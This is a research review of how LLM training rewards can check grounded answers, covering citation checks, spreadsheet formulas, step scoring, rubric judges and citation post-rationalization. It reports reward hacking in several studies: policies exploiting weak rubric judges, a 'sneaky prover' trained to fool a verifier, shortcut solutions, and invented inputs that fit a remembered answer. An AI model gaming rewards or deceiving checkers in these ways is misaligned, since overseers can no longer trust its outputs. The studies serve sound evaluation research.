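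A program can also search a quotation for the claimed detail, which would catch some bad quotations that match the source exactly. GopherCite was once asked what day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match. It answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted the poem accurately, but the quoted lines contain no date. A search for the date in those lines would have led the program to reject the answer.

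The check is harder to apply to figures because the same amount can be written in different ways. An annual report may print revenue as 457,000, in thousands, or as 457.3, in millions, and a model could reasonably give either as $457 million. The program has to convert units and allow for rounding, but each allowance makes it accept some wrong figures. It should also match only complete numbers, so that "45" doesn't match "457".

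A quotation can contain the claimed detail and still not support the claim. In another example, GopherCite had to name a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team. It answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence that names Castleford and its team but mentions neither the county nor the river. Raters marked the answer as plausible but unsupported.

A comparison by Menick and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often a program would accept a passage that human raters would not. They paired an existing question-answering system's answers with retrieved 100-word passages that always contained the answer. Raters found 58.3% of these pairs plausible and supported, compared with 3.5% for random sentences. A program would have accepted the remaining pairs, about four in ten, though some of those may have failed because the answer was implausible and not because of the passage.

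In the annual report example, the answer that mistakes cost of sales for revenue passes all four checks if the model quotes the cost line exactly. A developer can catch this by also requiring the quoted line to contain the word "revenue" and the right year. That works for a table with known labels, but in prose the same quantity may appear as "sales" or "turnover", or be named two sentences before the figure.

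### Combining an exact check with a judged one

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, used a string search only for the answer itself. Their models received a question with a set of documents and wrote statements with citations to those documents. A program checked whether each statement contained a known right answer, word for word. If it did, a second model trained to decide whether one text implies another judged whether the cited documents supported it. The rewards for each statement were as follows, with the last column showing what happens without the penalty for bad citations:

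| Statement | Reward | Reward without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, supporting citation | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, citation that doesn't support it | 0 | 0.5 |
| No right answer, any citation | 0 | 0 |

The models trained first on 300 questions that the documents could answer, then on 3,000 questions, half of which had no answer in the documents. In this second stage, the models also earned a reward for refusing the unanswerable questions. The main measure, Trust-Score, averages the quality of answers, refusals and citations. It rose by 11.5 points on average for models that reason before answering and by 7.0 for models that don't.

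The results were less consistent for models that had already been trained on examples written by GPT-4. For these, the extra training raised Trust-Score by about 4 points on questions that need long explanations and lowered it by 7 to 10 points on questions that need a list. Sim and colleagues suggest that the strict reward made the models too cautious, so they gave only one or two sure answers when the documents contained more. They also blame exact matching, which marks a right answer wrong if its punctuation differs.

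Without the penalty for bad citations, the models began to answer nearly every question, including those the documents couldn't answer. On one set of 1,000 questions, of which 295 were answerable, the 8B model's refusal score fell from 67.96 to 22.78. (The paper's text calls this a citation score, but a figure caption labels it the refusal score.) A model that answers every question gets exactly 22.78, the average of 0 for refusals and 45.56 for answering the right questions.

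The reward for each question doesn't fully explain this, because refusing an unanswerable question still got a higher reward than answering it. Perhaps answering the other questions was rewarded so highly that the model learned to answer the unanswerable ones too. The smaller 4B model's refusal score hardly changed, probably because it had answered almost everything even with the penalty.

The check in the last row of the table can miss invented specifics. Suppose a model answers the growth question with "Revenue rose by 10.9%", cites the right page, and then adds an invented claim, with the same citation, that sales in Brazil grew by 14%. The revenue statement earns the full score of 1. The Brazil statement doesn't contain the expected answer, so the program doesn't check its citation, and the invented figure doesn't lower the score.

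## What does a checkable calculation add?

The growth rate in the annual report example doesn't appear on page 61, so no quotation can contain it. To check it, a program has to repeat the calculation, which has four parts. The inputs are 412 and 457. The formula is the change divided by the earlier figure. The arithmetic is 45/412 = 10.9%. The conclusion is the answer's interpretation of the result, such as "demand recovered in 2025".

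A program can check the arithmetic using only the answer. It needs the source to check the inputs and an independent definition of "growth rate" to check the formula. It can confirm that "rose" matches the sign of the result, but it cannot confirm that demand recovered, since the company may have raised its prices.

Suppose a model writes, without opening the report, that revenue rose from $500 million to $555 million, and that 55/500 is 11.0%. The division is correct, so a developer who rewards only correct arithmetic will give this answer full marks. The result is also close to the true growth rate. A model with a rough memory of that rate could produce round inputs to fit it.

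### Tying each input to a place in the source

The remedy is to tie each input to a location in the source. The model names the revenue row and the two years, or writes a spreadsheet formula such as =(C5-B5)/B5, and a program fetches 412 and 457. An invented figure such as 500 has no cell to refer to, but the developer must also forbid typed numbers, because =(555-500)/500 would still run. If the model writes the figures itself, the program can check that they appear in an exact quotation.

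*Proof-Carrying Numbers* (Solatorio, 2025) applies the same idea to what readers see, without training the model. The model links each number to a structured record, and the display software marks a number as verified only if it matches its record.

Binding stops invented inputs, but a model can still pick the wrong row or the wrong formula:

| Calculation | Arithmetic | Figures at the stated location | Row | Formula |
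|---|---|---|---|---|
| (555 − 500)/500 = 11.0% | Right | Missing | None | Right |
| (301 − 268)/268 = 12.3% | Right | Present | Wrong: cost of sales | Right |
| (457 − 412)/457 = 9.8% | Right | Present | Right | Wrong: divides by the later year |

A checker can catch the use of a wrong row or formula only if it knows which row and formula the question calls for. *FinVerify* (2026) sorts errors in financial answers into five categories, and only one covers mistakes made with the right inputs and formula. The others include using the wrong period, comparing figures in different units, and defining the quantity incorrectly.

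*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) presents a checker that tests all of this for company filings. It relies on XBRL, a format in which companies tag each figure in their accounts with what it measures, its period and its unit. For each input, the checker looks for a tagged figure that matches on all three and takes the value from the filing. It gets the formula from the question, the filing or a registry of standard definitions, but never from the answer it is checking. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of equations can all hold at once, then tests the answer, allowing only for rounding. The growth rate is 10.92% before rounding, and an answer given to one decimal place may differ from that by at most 0.05 percentage points, so 10.9% passes and 11.0% fails. The checker abstains if it can't establish an input or a formula.

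The checker accepted no answer known to be wrong across six answering models and three sets of questions. Of Qwen3-30B's answers to 600 questions, the checker accepted 304 right ones, while a language model judge accepted 166 right ones and 87 wrong ones.

The checker mistakenly rejected 63 of Qwen3-30B's right answers. For the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected 73 right answers and accepted only 35. The checker still relies on a language model to propose what each input means, and in one case this led it to test a correct 2025 answer against 2026 figures. A developer who used these verdicts as a reward would penalize the weaker model for most of its right answers.

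The 600 questions also suit the method unusually well, because Hall and colleagues built them from the same relationships between tagged figures that the checker uses. The checker abstained far more often on the other two sets, including on 20% to 38% of the questions in one of them.

### The right number from the wrong row

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how often current models choose the wrong row. It gave three models 540 questions about filings with the US securities regulator. A program checked whether each number in their answers matched the source, and separately whether it referred to the right company, quantity, period, unit and scope. The figures are percentages of the numbers the program could score.

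| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the source | 99.0 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Refers to the right thing | 93.8 | 94.7 | 84.6 |
| Matches the source but refers to the wrong thing | 6.2 | 5.3 | 14.9 |

The models seldom miscopied a number. Between 68% and 82% of the claims that failed any check had a correct number attached to the wrong thing. Asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The filings list that number as the holding of one firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645. On questions about group totals, fewer than half of each model's numbers referred to the right thing, though these questions covered only nine groups.

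An answer key catches most of these errors. Of the 374 errors with a reference figure, 337 differed from it, so an ordinary outcome reward would have marked them wrong. The other 37 matched it, mostly by citing the right amount for the wrong period. Checking the row therefore adds most where nobody has recorded the answer, as with most of the figures in a ten-page analysis.

But such a check is hard to build. The first version of the program counted 70.8% of Claude's numbers as referring to the right thing. After Zhu and colleagues corrected 18 kinds of error in the program, the figure rose to 93.8%, though Claude's answers had not changed. Which row is right also depends partly on convention. Of the 216 rules that determine the reference answers, 194 are the researchers' own choices, and other reasonable choices could change some of those answers.

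### Training models to write formulas

*Fortune* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses executable calculations to set a training reward. The model reads a table and a question, reasons in words, and writes a spreadsheet formula, which a program runs. The reward is 1 if the formula returns the right answer, 0.2 if it runs but returns a wrong one, and 0 if it doesn't run. The 0.2 encourages a model to write valid formulas even when it can't yet solve the problem.

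For comparison, the researchers trained the same models to answer in words, rewarding only right answers. They also tested training models to imitate examples written by GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of right answers a 7B model gave on FinQA, a set of questions about company financial reports, and its average across seven sets of questions about tables.

| Training | FinQA, words | FinQA, formula | Seven sets, words | Seven sets, formula |
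|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 34.4 | 51.9 | 36.1 |
| Imitation | 59.5 | 58.3 | 61.2 | 60.9 |
| Reward | 64.3 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
| Imitation, then reward | 64.8 | 69.2 | 66.5 | 68.5 |

Most of the improvement in writing formulas came from imitation, but the reward then added nearly 11 points on FinQA. After both stages, models that wrote formulas scored higher on financial reports than models that answered in words, but lower on some simpler tasks, such as looking up figures in airline companies' tables (79.1% against 85.4%). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding a formula that runs, because the models that answered in words had no equivalent of the 0.2 reward.

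The reward depends on whether the formula runs and what it returns, not on which cells it uses. For a question about which year had higher revenue, a formula that compares the two years' costs of sales also returns 2025 and earns 1. Under the rule as stated, a formula that contains only the answer also earns 1. If the table lacks the figure, an answer that says so earns 0 because it isn't a formula, while a calculation with invented inputs earns 0.2. *SheetAlign* (2026), which trains models to write programs that edit spreadsheets, also gives a small positive reward to programs that run but produce the wrong result.

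About three in ten of the trained model's answers on FinQA were still wrong. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) counts a different system's errors on the same questions, and the counts suggest what kinds of errors remain. When that system wrote programs instead of calculating in words, and used a better search component, its arithmetic errors fell from 208 to 25. Errors in combining several tables barely changed, from 76 to 77. Together with errors in extracting figures, they made up 58.5% of the remaining errors.

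A developer can directly reward a model for choosing the right tables. In *ReasonTabQA* (2026), a program lists the tables that a model's code opens and compares them with the tables that annotators marked as necessary. Like the reward for listing the right passages, this reward doesn't stop the model from reading the wrong row.

Formulas also need to be tested. *FormaFin* (2026) trains a model to turn written clauses that set financial limits into formulas, and rewards it according to tests run by a solver. These tests worked better as a reward than a language model's judgement. The remaining errors were small, such as a wrong threshold, and showed up only when the formula was tested near the limit. For example, if a clause allows debt of up to 3 times earnings but the formula allows 3.5, the formula gives the right verdict for a company at 2 or 5 and the wrong one for a company at 3.2.

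### Scoring the steps in mathematics

Research on rewarding steps developed largely in mathematics, where the problem contains all the inputs and the difficulty is in the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each step (process supervision) with feedback on the final answer alone. It used grade-school word problems, and people checked the reasoning for mistakes.

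Feedback on steps and feedback on final answers led to similar numbers of wrong answers, and feedback on answers needed less labelling. But getting sound reasoning behind the right answers required either feedback on steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate that feedback. Among solutions with a right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% in the best earlier system to 3.4% in the researchers' system.

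*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions. The researchers trained one reward model to predict these labels and another to predict only whether the final answer was right. For each of 500 test problems, they generated 1,860 solutions and had each reward model pick one. The model trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

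In that experiment the reward models only chose among finished solutions. Using step scores as a training reward has proved harder. *VeriGate* reports that when training optimized the combined step scores directly, the scores rose while the number of right answers stayed flat. Its method therefore uses step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, because an outcome reward then gives the model nothing to learn from. This raised average accuracy by about 20% for a 1.5B model and 12% for a 7B model.

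Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested whether models can judge the steps in solutions to problems at the level of the international mathematics olympiads. Three leading models wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They marked 780 as wrong because the step contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were flawless.

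The researchers then asked 29 models to find the wrong steps. Many of the weaker models marked nearly every step as right. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps but caught only 14% of the wrong ones. One reward model built to judge steps scored 37.3 on this test, compared with 78.3 on an older test that required finding the first error. GPT-5 did best, with an average accuracy of 86.5% across right and wrong steps. Newer models may do better, but they also write the solutions that need checking.

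A consistent mistake can be harder to notice than an isolated one. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes an experiment that altered numbers in mathematical solutions. Two of the model judges accepted the damaged solutions more often when the final answer was also changed to match the error. The calculation with 500 and 555 is consistent in the same way.

### Right answers by the wrong method

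The problem that Uesato and colleagues found in grade-school mathematics persists at higher levels. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that replace the essential step of a science or mathematics problem with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fits. A panel of three language models judged the solutions without seeing the reference answers.

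The panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, so they don't measure how often right answers came from shortcuts at each level. Across the two harder levels, the share of right answers that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

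The panel is not very accurate. Compared with subject experts' labels, it missed 40 of 103 shortcuts and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 sound solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, but at these error rates that follows only where more than about 30% of the solutions used shortcuts. Below that, false alarms would outnumber misses. The 2.2% rate for textbook problems is also far below the 17% false alarm rate, so the panel's accuracy must vary a good deal between sets. The rise with difficulty is probably real, since it appears in all three subjects, but the individual percentages are rough.

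The definition also covers some sound work. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the product's sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The researchers count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended derivation. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so the multiplication proves the answer. This is a good solution for a developer who wants right answers that anyone can check.

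Other shortcuts leave the answer unsupported, and models can often avoid them. When the researchers told three strong models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up, the shortcut rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9% under the strictest instructions. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of solutions that were correct and used no shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems.

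This study also scored answers leniently by the standards of an annual report. It accepted any number within 5% of the reference, so the 11.0% calculated from invented revenue would have counted as correct for the growth question.

### Writing solutions that a weaker model can check

Solutions can also become harder to check when training rewards only the final answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to prevent this with two models of very different sizes. The larger model (the prover) solves grade-school problems, and the smaller one (the verifier) estimates whether each solution is right.

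Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The verifier first trains on solutions whose answers are known to be right or wrong. The prover is then rewarded most for right solutions that the verifier rates highly when it plays the helpful role, and for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly when it plays the sneaky role. The next round adds the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data, so tricks that worked before tend to stop working.

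In a published example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36, which a calculator would catch. By the third round, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. This arithmetic is correct, but one of the inputs is wrong, because the prover multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three. Two examples can't establish a trend, but Kirchner and colleagues found that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on.

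OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that people also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had involved only the small verifier. When the researchers instead rewarded only right answers, it reports, people under time pressure made nearly twice as many errors in judging the solutions as they had with less heavily trained models.

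Training for checkable solutions improved accuracy only half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax. They tested the method on a single set of problems, and training requires known answers.

The verifier could judge these solutions because each problem stated all its inputs. Because a question about an annual report doesn't include all the inputs, the verifier would also need page 61, just as Wen and colleagues' reward model needed the story.

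## What goes wrong when another model judges the steps?

Even a checker that has page 61 must decide whether the page supports the claim, and a program can rarely do this alone. Suppose the annual report states that volumes were flat and that the increase in revenue came from higher prices. A model might correctly answer that customers paid more for the same quantity of goods, or wrongly answer that revenue rose because of an increase in volumes. A program that compares words would score the wrong answer higher, because it shares several words with the report and the correct answer shares almost none.

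Developers therefore often leave the decision to a second language model, the judge. The judge usually grades the answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria with a weight for each. The reward is the combined weight of the criteria it marks as met, divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the growth rate, 3 for the reason revenue rose and 2 for the effect of exchange rates. If the judge marks only the first and last as met, the reward is 0.7.

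Judges make mistakes, such as trusting fake references, and training can make a rare mistake common. Suppose the judge accepts "revenue reflected market conditions" as a reason 60% of the time. If one in twenty answers contains that sentence before training, a developer who tests the judge then will find that the sentence misleads it in only 3% of answers. But the sentence gets a higher reward on average than admitting that the model found no reason, so training makes it more frequent. Once every answer contains it, the judge wrongly gives credit 60% of the time, even though the judge hasn't changed.

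### A weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training the same 7B model with two judges. The training set had about 12,500 open-ended questions in medicine and about 19,800 in science, each with its own rubric. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The panel's verdicts never affected the reward, so the policy wasn't trained to satisfy the panel.

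Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel majority before training | Wrong acceptances before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
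|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39% at first, 65% at the end |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28% throughout |

The 39% is much higher than the 10.3% partly because the untrained model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria by weight. If a judge wrongly accepts 10 of every 100 criteria and correctly accepts another 20, a third of its acceptances are wrong.

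The growth from 39% to 65% is harder to interpret, because as a policy runs out of real improvements, mistakes make up more of any new credit even if they are no more frequent than before. But the panel's scores also show that training stopped helping. In medicine, when training with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising until about the end. Policies of 14B and 32B parameters scored higher with the panel, but their share of mistaken new credits also grew by about 25 points.

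HealthBench, a medical benchmark with its own criteria, showed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. (The paper says the policy lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give about 20%.) With the strong judge, the score peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Both policies finished above their starting point, so by these scores even training with the weak judge was better than no training. But a developer who sees only the weak judge's score would have difficulty knowing when to stop training.

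Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and calculate how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

The two judges differ less in accuracy than these results might suggest. The researchers compared both with human experts on a separate set of answers, using a score out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, about the same as the panel members, and GPT-4o-mini scored 4 to 6 points lower. A modest difference in accuracy can apparently have a large effect when a policy trains against the judge, although each condition had only one training run.

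### Three kinds of mistaken credit

To find out what the training judges got wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence each of 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, and had a smaller model sort the explanations. They told GPT-5.4 to leave out the subject matter, so the published examples are abstract. In one, the judge checked for a recommendation but not for the required explanation of why it was necessary.

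The table below illustrates the three main categories using a real criterion from the medical rubrics and invented answers. The criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

| Mistake | Share of cases | An answer that might get the credit | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." | The dilution |
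| Implied content credited as stated | 34.6% | "Haemoglobin levels often fall in healthy pregnancies." | The explanation, which the judge supplies itself |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | "The body makes more blood during pregnancy." | The comparison of plasma with red cells |

The judges accepted some partly met criteria even though the grading prompt told them to accept a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them, except where the parts were merely examples, so unclear instructions don't explain these mistakes. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same and barely changed during training. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a way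 to study the causes more directly, by planting known biases in a judge and observing how they lead to reward hacking.

The grading prompt also didn't include a source document, so the judges could check a claim only against the criterion and their own memory. If a rubric for the annual report required revenue in Brazil but didn't give a figure or indicate that the report has none, even a careful judge could accept the invented $31 million.

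### When the rubric leaves out errors

A judge can also apply the rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

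| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers became nearly three times as long. The share of inclusion criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

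A model judging with a rubric gives credit for an additional statement if it matches a criterion, but usually deducts nothing if it is false. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every false statement a bad one might contain.

Two details make the fall in factual correctness less dramatic. When the panel worked without the rubric, its instructions were to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions explain some of its preference for the untrained model's answers. Also, answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but about the same proportion of their claims were false. The trained policy seems to have made more false statements mainly because it made more statements, which is still worse for a reader who relies on all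 of them.

The evidence for the rubric's role is also only correlational, since the researchers did not retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric. The strong judge did reduce the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 with the strong judge and 1.65 with the weak one.

### Rewarding agreement between steps

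Other experiments have found that judging the steps can improve answers. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents VERITAS, a method for training search agents whose steps agree with each other. It measures whether each search query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the next piece of reasoning uses the retrieved text properly, and whether the final reasoning supports the answer.

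Existing agents already did well on search queries, so the researchers rewarded only the other two measures. To score the use of retrieved text, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and trained a 14B judge on most of them. This judge agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples. For the final answer, a program checked whether it appeared in the preceding reasoning.

The best version rewarded right answers and the use of retrieved text. The figures are averages over seven sets of questions, as percentages.

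| | Outcome reward only | With the judged reward |
|---|---|---|
| Query follows from the reasoning | 84.6 | 84.2 |
| Reasoning uses the retrieved text | 60.8 | 69.7 |
| Answer appears in the reasoning | 80.8 | 86.9 |
| Right answers | 43.1 | 44.7 |

Adding the program's check as a further reward brought no further gain in right answers, which averaged 44.5%.

The increase from 60.8 to 69.7 is weak evidence because it was measured by the same judge that gave the reward. The paper describes a separate judge as a safeguard against this, but uses it to evaluate existing agents. The 1.6-point gain in accuracy is smaller but more convincing because it doesn't depend on the judge. Accuracy rose on all seven sets, and three more training runs gave averages between 44.2% and 44.6%.

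Zhou and colleagues also found that the judged reward had to be small and start late. A right answer earned 1, while the judged reward had a weight of 0.05 and began after the policy had been through the training questions once. When they applied it from the start, the judge's score rose further, to 76.6, but right answers fell to 43.3%, almost the same as with no judged reward. They call this reward hacking. Both runs used the same judge, so its accuracy alone did not determine whether it helped.

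Longer answers are harder to score because there is no single right answer to compare them with. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents RioRAG, which bases the reward on small facts checked across several sources. The method doesn't require the policy to imitate a stronger model. The paper reports that RioRAG improved factual recall and faithfulness on the LongFact and RAGChecker benchmarks.

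A judge has less room to give partial credit when it checks one small fact, such as whether 2025 revenue was $457 million. Comparing sources can expose a figure that appears in only one of them, but agreement is weak evidence if the sources copied each other. A newspaper article may repeat a wrong figure from a press release.

### Evidence in images

If the source is a chart or a photograph, a program can't search it for a quotation. A model can answer a question about a chart correctly while inventing the visual details that supposedly support its answer. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewarding visual evidence prevents this.

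Their main task consisted of questions about images, some of them harmful, so the model had to decide whether to answer or refuse. The basic reward scored this decision and the answer's overlap with the words of a reference answer. The researchers then added a reward for visual evidence. A large model had listed the things visible in each image, about 19 on average, and a program checked how many of them the answer mentioned:

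evidence score = 1.5 × √(share of the list mentioned)

The reward included half of this score. If an answer mentions four of the 16 entries in a list, it scores 0.75 and the reward rises by 0.375, even if nothing it says about them is true. A penalty for words that appeared in neither the list nor the reference answer also failed to check whether the answer's statements were true. If the list contains "dog", "sofa" and "cat", an answer that puts the wrong animal on the sofa can avoid the penalty, but one that correctly mentions a lamp is penalized if the lamp is missing from both the list and the reference answer.

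The researchers then measured how many of each trained model's answers showed reward hacking. The rate rose with the keyword reward at every model size:

| Model size | Without the evidence reward | With the keyword evidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 11.9% | 14.1% |

For questions about charts, the researchers used a judge that could see the image and decide whether it supported the answer's main claims. They told the judge that simply naming objects in a stock refusal did not count. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

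Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the checker is reliable. This is plausible, but their comparison is less controlled than they suggest. They changed the task along with the checker, and did not report results for the keyword program on charts or the vision judge on the safety questions. They also used the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to judge the chart answers in training and to evaluate the results, so the policy may have learned to produce answers that this particular model scores highly.

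The increase from the keyword program is small, about seven of the 320 test answers at 2B, although there was an increase at all four model sizes. For these questions, the evaluation instructions also defined hacking mostly as needless refusals and generic answers, so the results don't directly support the researchers' explanation that the models had begun to list objects for credit.

*V-Rubrics* (2026) describes another approach, in which a strong model reads the image before training begins. Gemini 3 Pro received the image and the reference answer for each of about 50,000 questions and wrote around seven criteria per question. Each criterion states one checkable point, such as a value in a chart, a step in the reasoning or a required format. The judge compares the answer being graded with each criterion, without seeing the image. If the growth question used a chart, one criterion might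 be that the answer gives 2025 revenue as $457 million, and the judge would only have to compare two pieces of text.

Some criteria, called pitfalls, describe likely errors. A pitfall might be using cost of sales instead of revenue. If the judge finds a pitfall in an answer, the answer loses its credit for both the final result and the other criteria. The judge also tries to identify the sentence that supports each verdict, and training applies the credit for that criterion only to the text up to that point.

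The researchers first trained an 8B model to imitate example answers, then compared two rewards. The table shows average scores on two groups of benchmarks.

| Model | General and academic questions | Visual mathematics, charts and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.63 | 58.56 |
| After imitation | 64.93 | 58.45 |
| Then trained with an answer reward | 66.25 | 61.94 |
| Then trained with answer and rubric rewards | 68.04 | 62.45 |

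The rubric added 1.8 points to the first group and 0.5 to the second. But in the first group, most of the improvement after imitation only made up for what imitation had lost, and the final model scored just 0.4 points higher than the original. On CharXiv, a test of reasoning about charts, the rubric lowered the score from 57.0 to 56.6. These benchmarks score final answers, so they don't measure whether the model invented fewer visual details. The judge isn't given the image, so it can't catch an invented detail unless a criterion covers it.

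### Which properties of a judge mattered

The comparison between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B is the best evidence about judges, because the policy, questions and rubrics stayed the same. The stronger judge accepted fewer claims that the answers had not made. Overall agreement can hide this kind of error. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another candidate judge that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, disagreed with the panel on 38.1% of medical verdicts, and nearly all of these disagreements were wrong acceptances. A developer should therefore count wrong acceptances separately, and recount them on the trained policy's answers, because training makes answers that the judge wrongly accepts more common.

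The judge also needs something specific to compare the answer with. In the image experiments, one judge had the image and the other had criteria that stated the relevant facts, and both were associated with better results. The keyword program had only a list of things in the picture, without how they were related. In the annual report example, a judge without page 61 has to rely on memory unless the criterion states that the growth rate is 10.9%.

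The case for penalizing errors is less certain. The medical rubrics seldom penalized them, and the answers accumulated false claims. *V-Rubrics* used a severe penalty and reported better scores, but its main comparisons don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the other criteria. A list of pitfalls also covers only the errors that someone anticipated. To catch an invented figure for Brazil that no criterion mentions, a judge would have to check every figure in the answer against the report. Even then, it couldn't tell whether the model had read a correct figure in the report or recalled it from memory.

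## Can a citation be correct and still not be where the answer came from?

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that has two documents, one saying that Berlin is the capital of Germany and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. When asked for the capital, the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have found the answer there, or it may have post-rationalized, which means it remembered the answer and then cited a document that agreed with it. In this example, post-rationalization becomes visible only if the model matches words carelessly and cites the nightlife document because it contains "Berlin".

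### Planting words to see whether the citation moves

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a model's statement stays the same, adding irrelevant text to a passage shouldn't change which passage the model cites. They asked Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer with citations, to answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They took a cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. Then they asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for the phrase.

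The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates cover only the answers in which the phrase reappeared, which made up 63% to 70% of all answers.

Wallat and colleagues treat a moved citation as a sign of post-rationalization. They acknowledge that this assumes the added words don't change where the model gets its answer, but they did not test the assumption. They also had Command R+ write its answer first without citations and then with them, which may encourage it to attach citations by matching words.

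### The same test without the planted words

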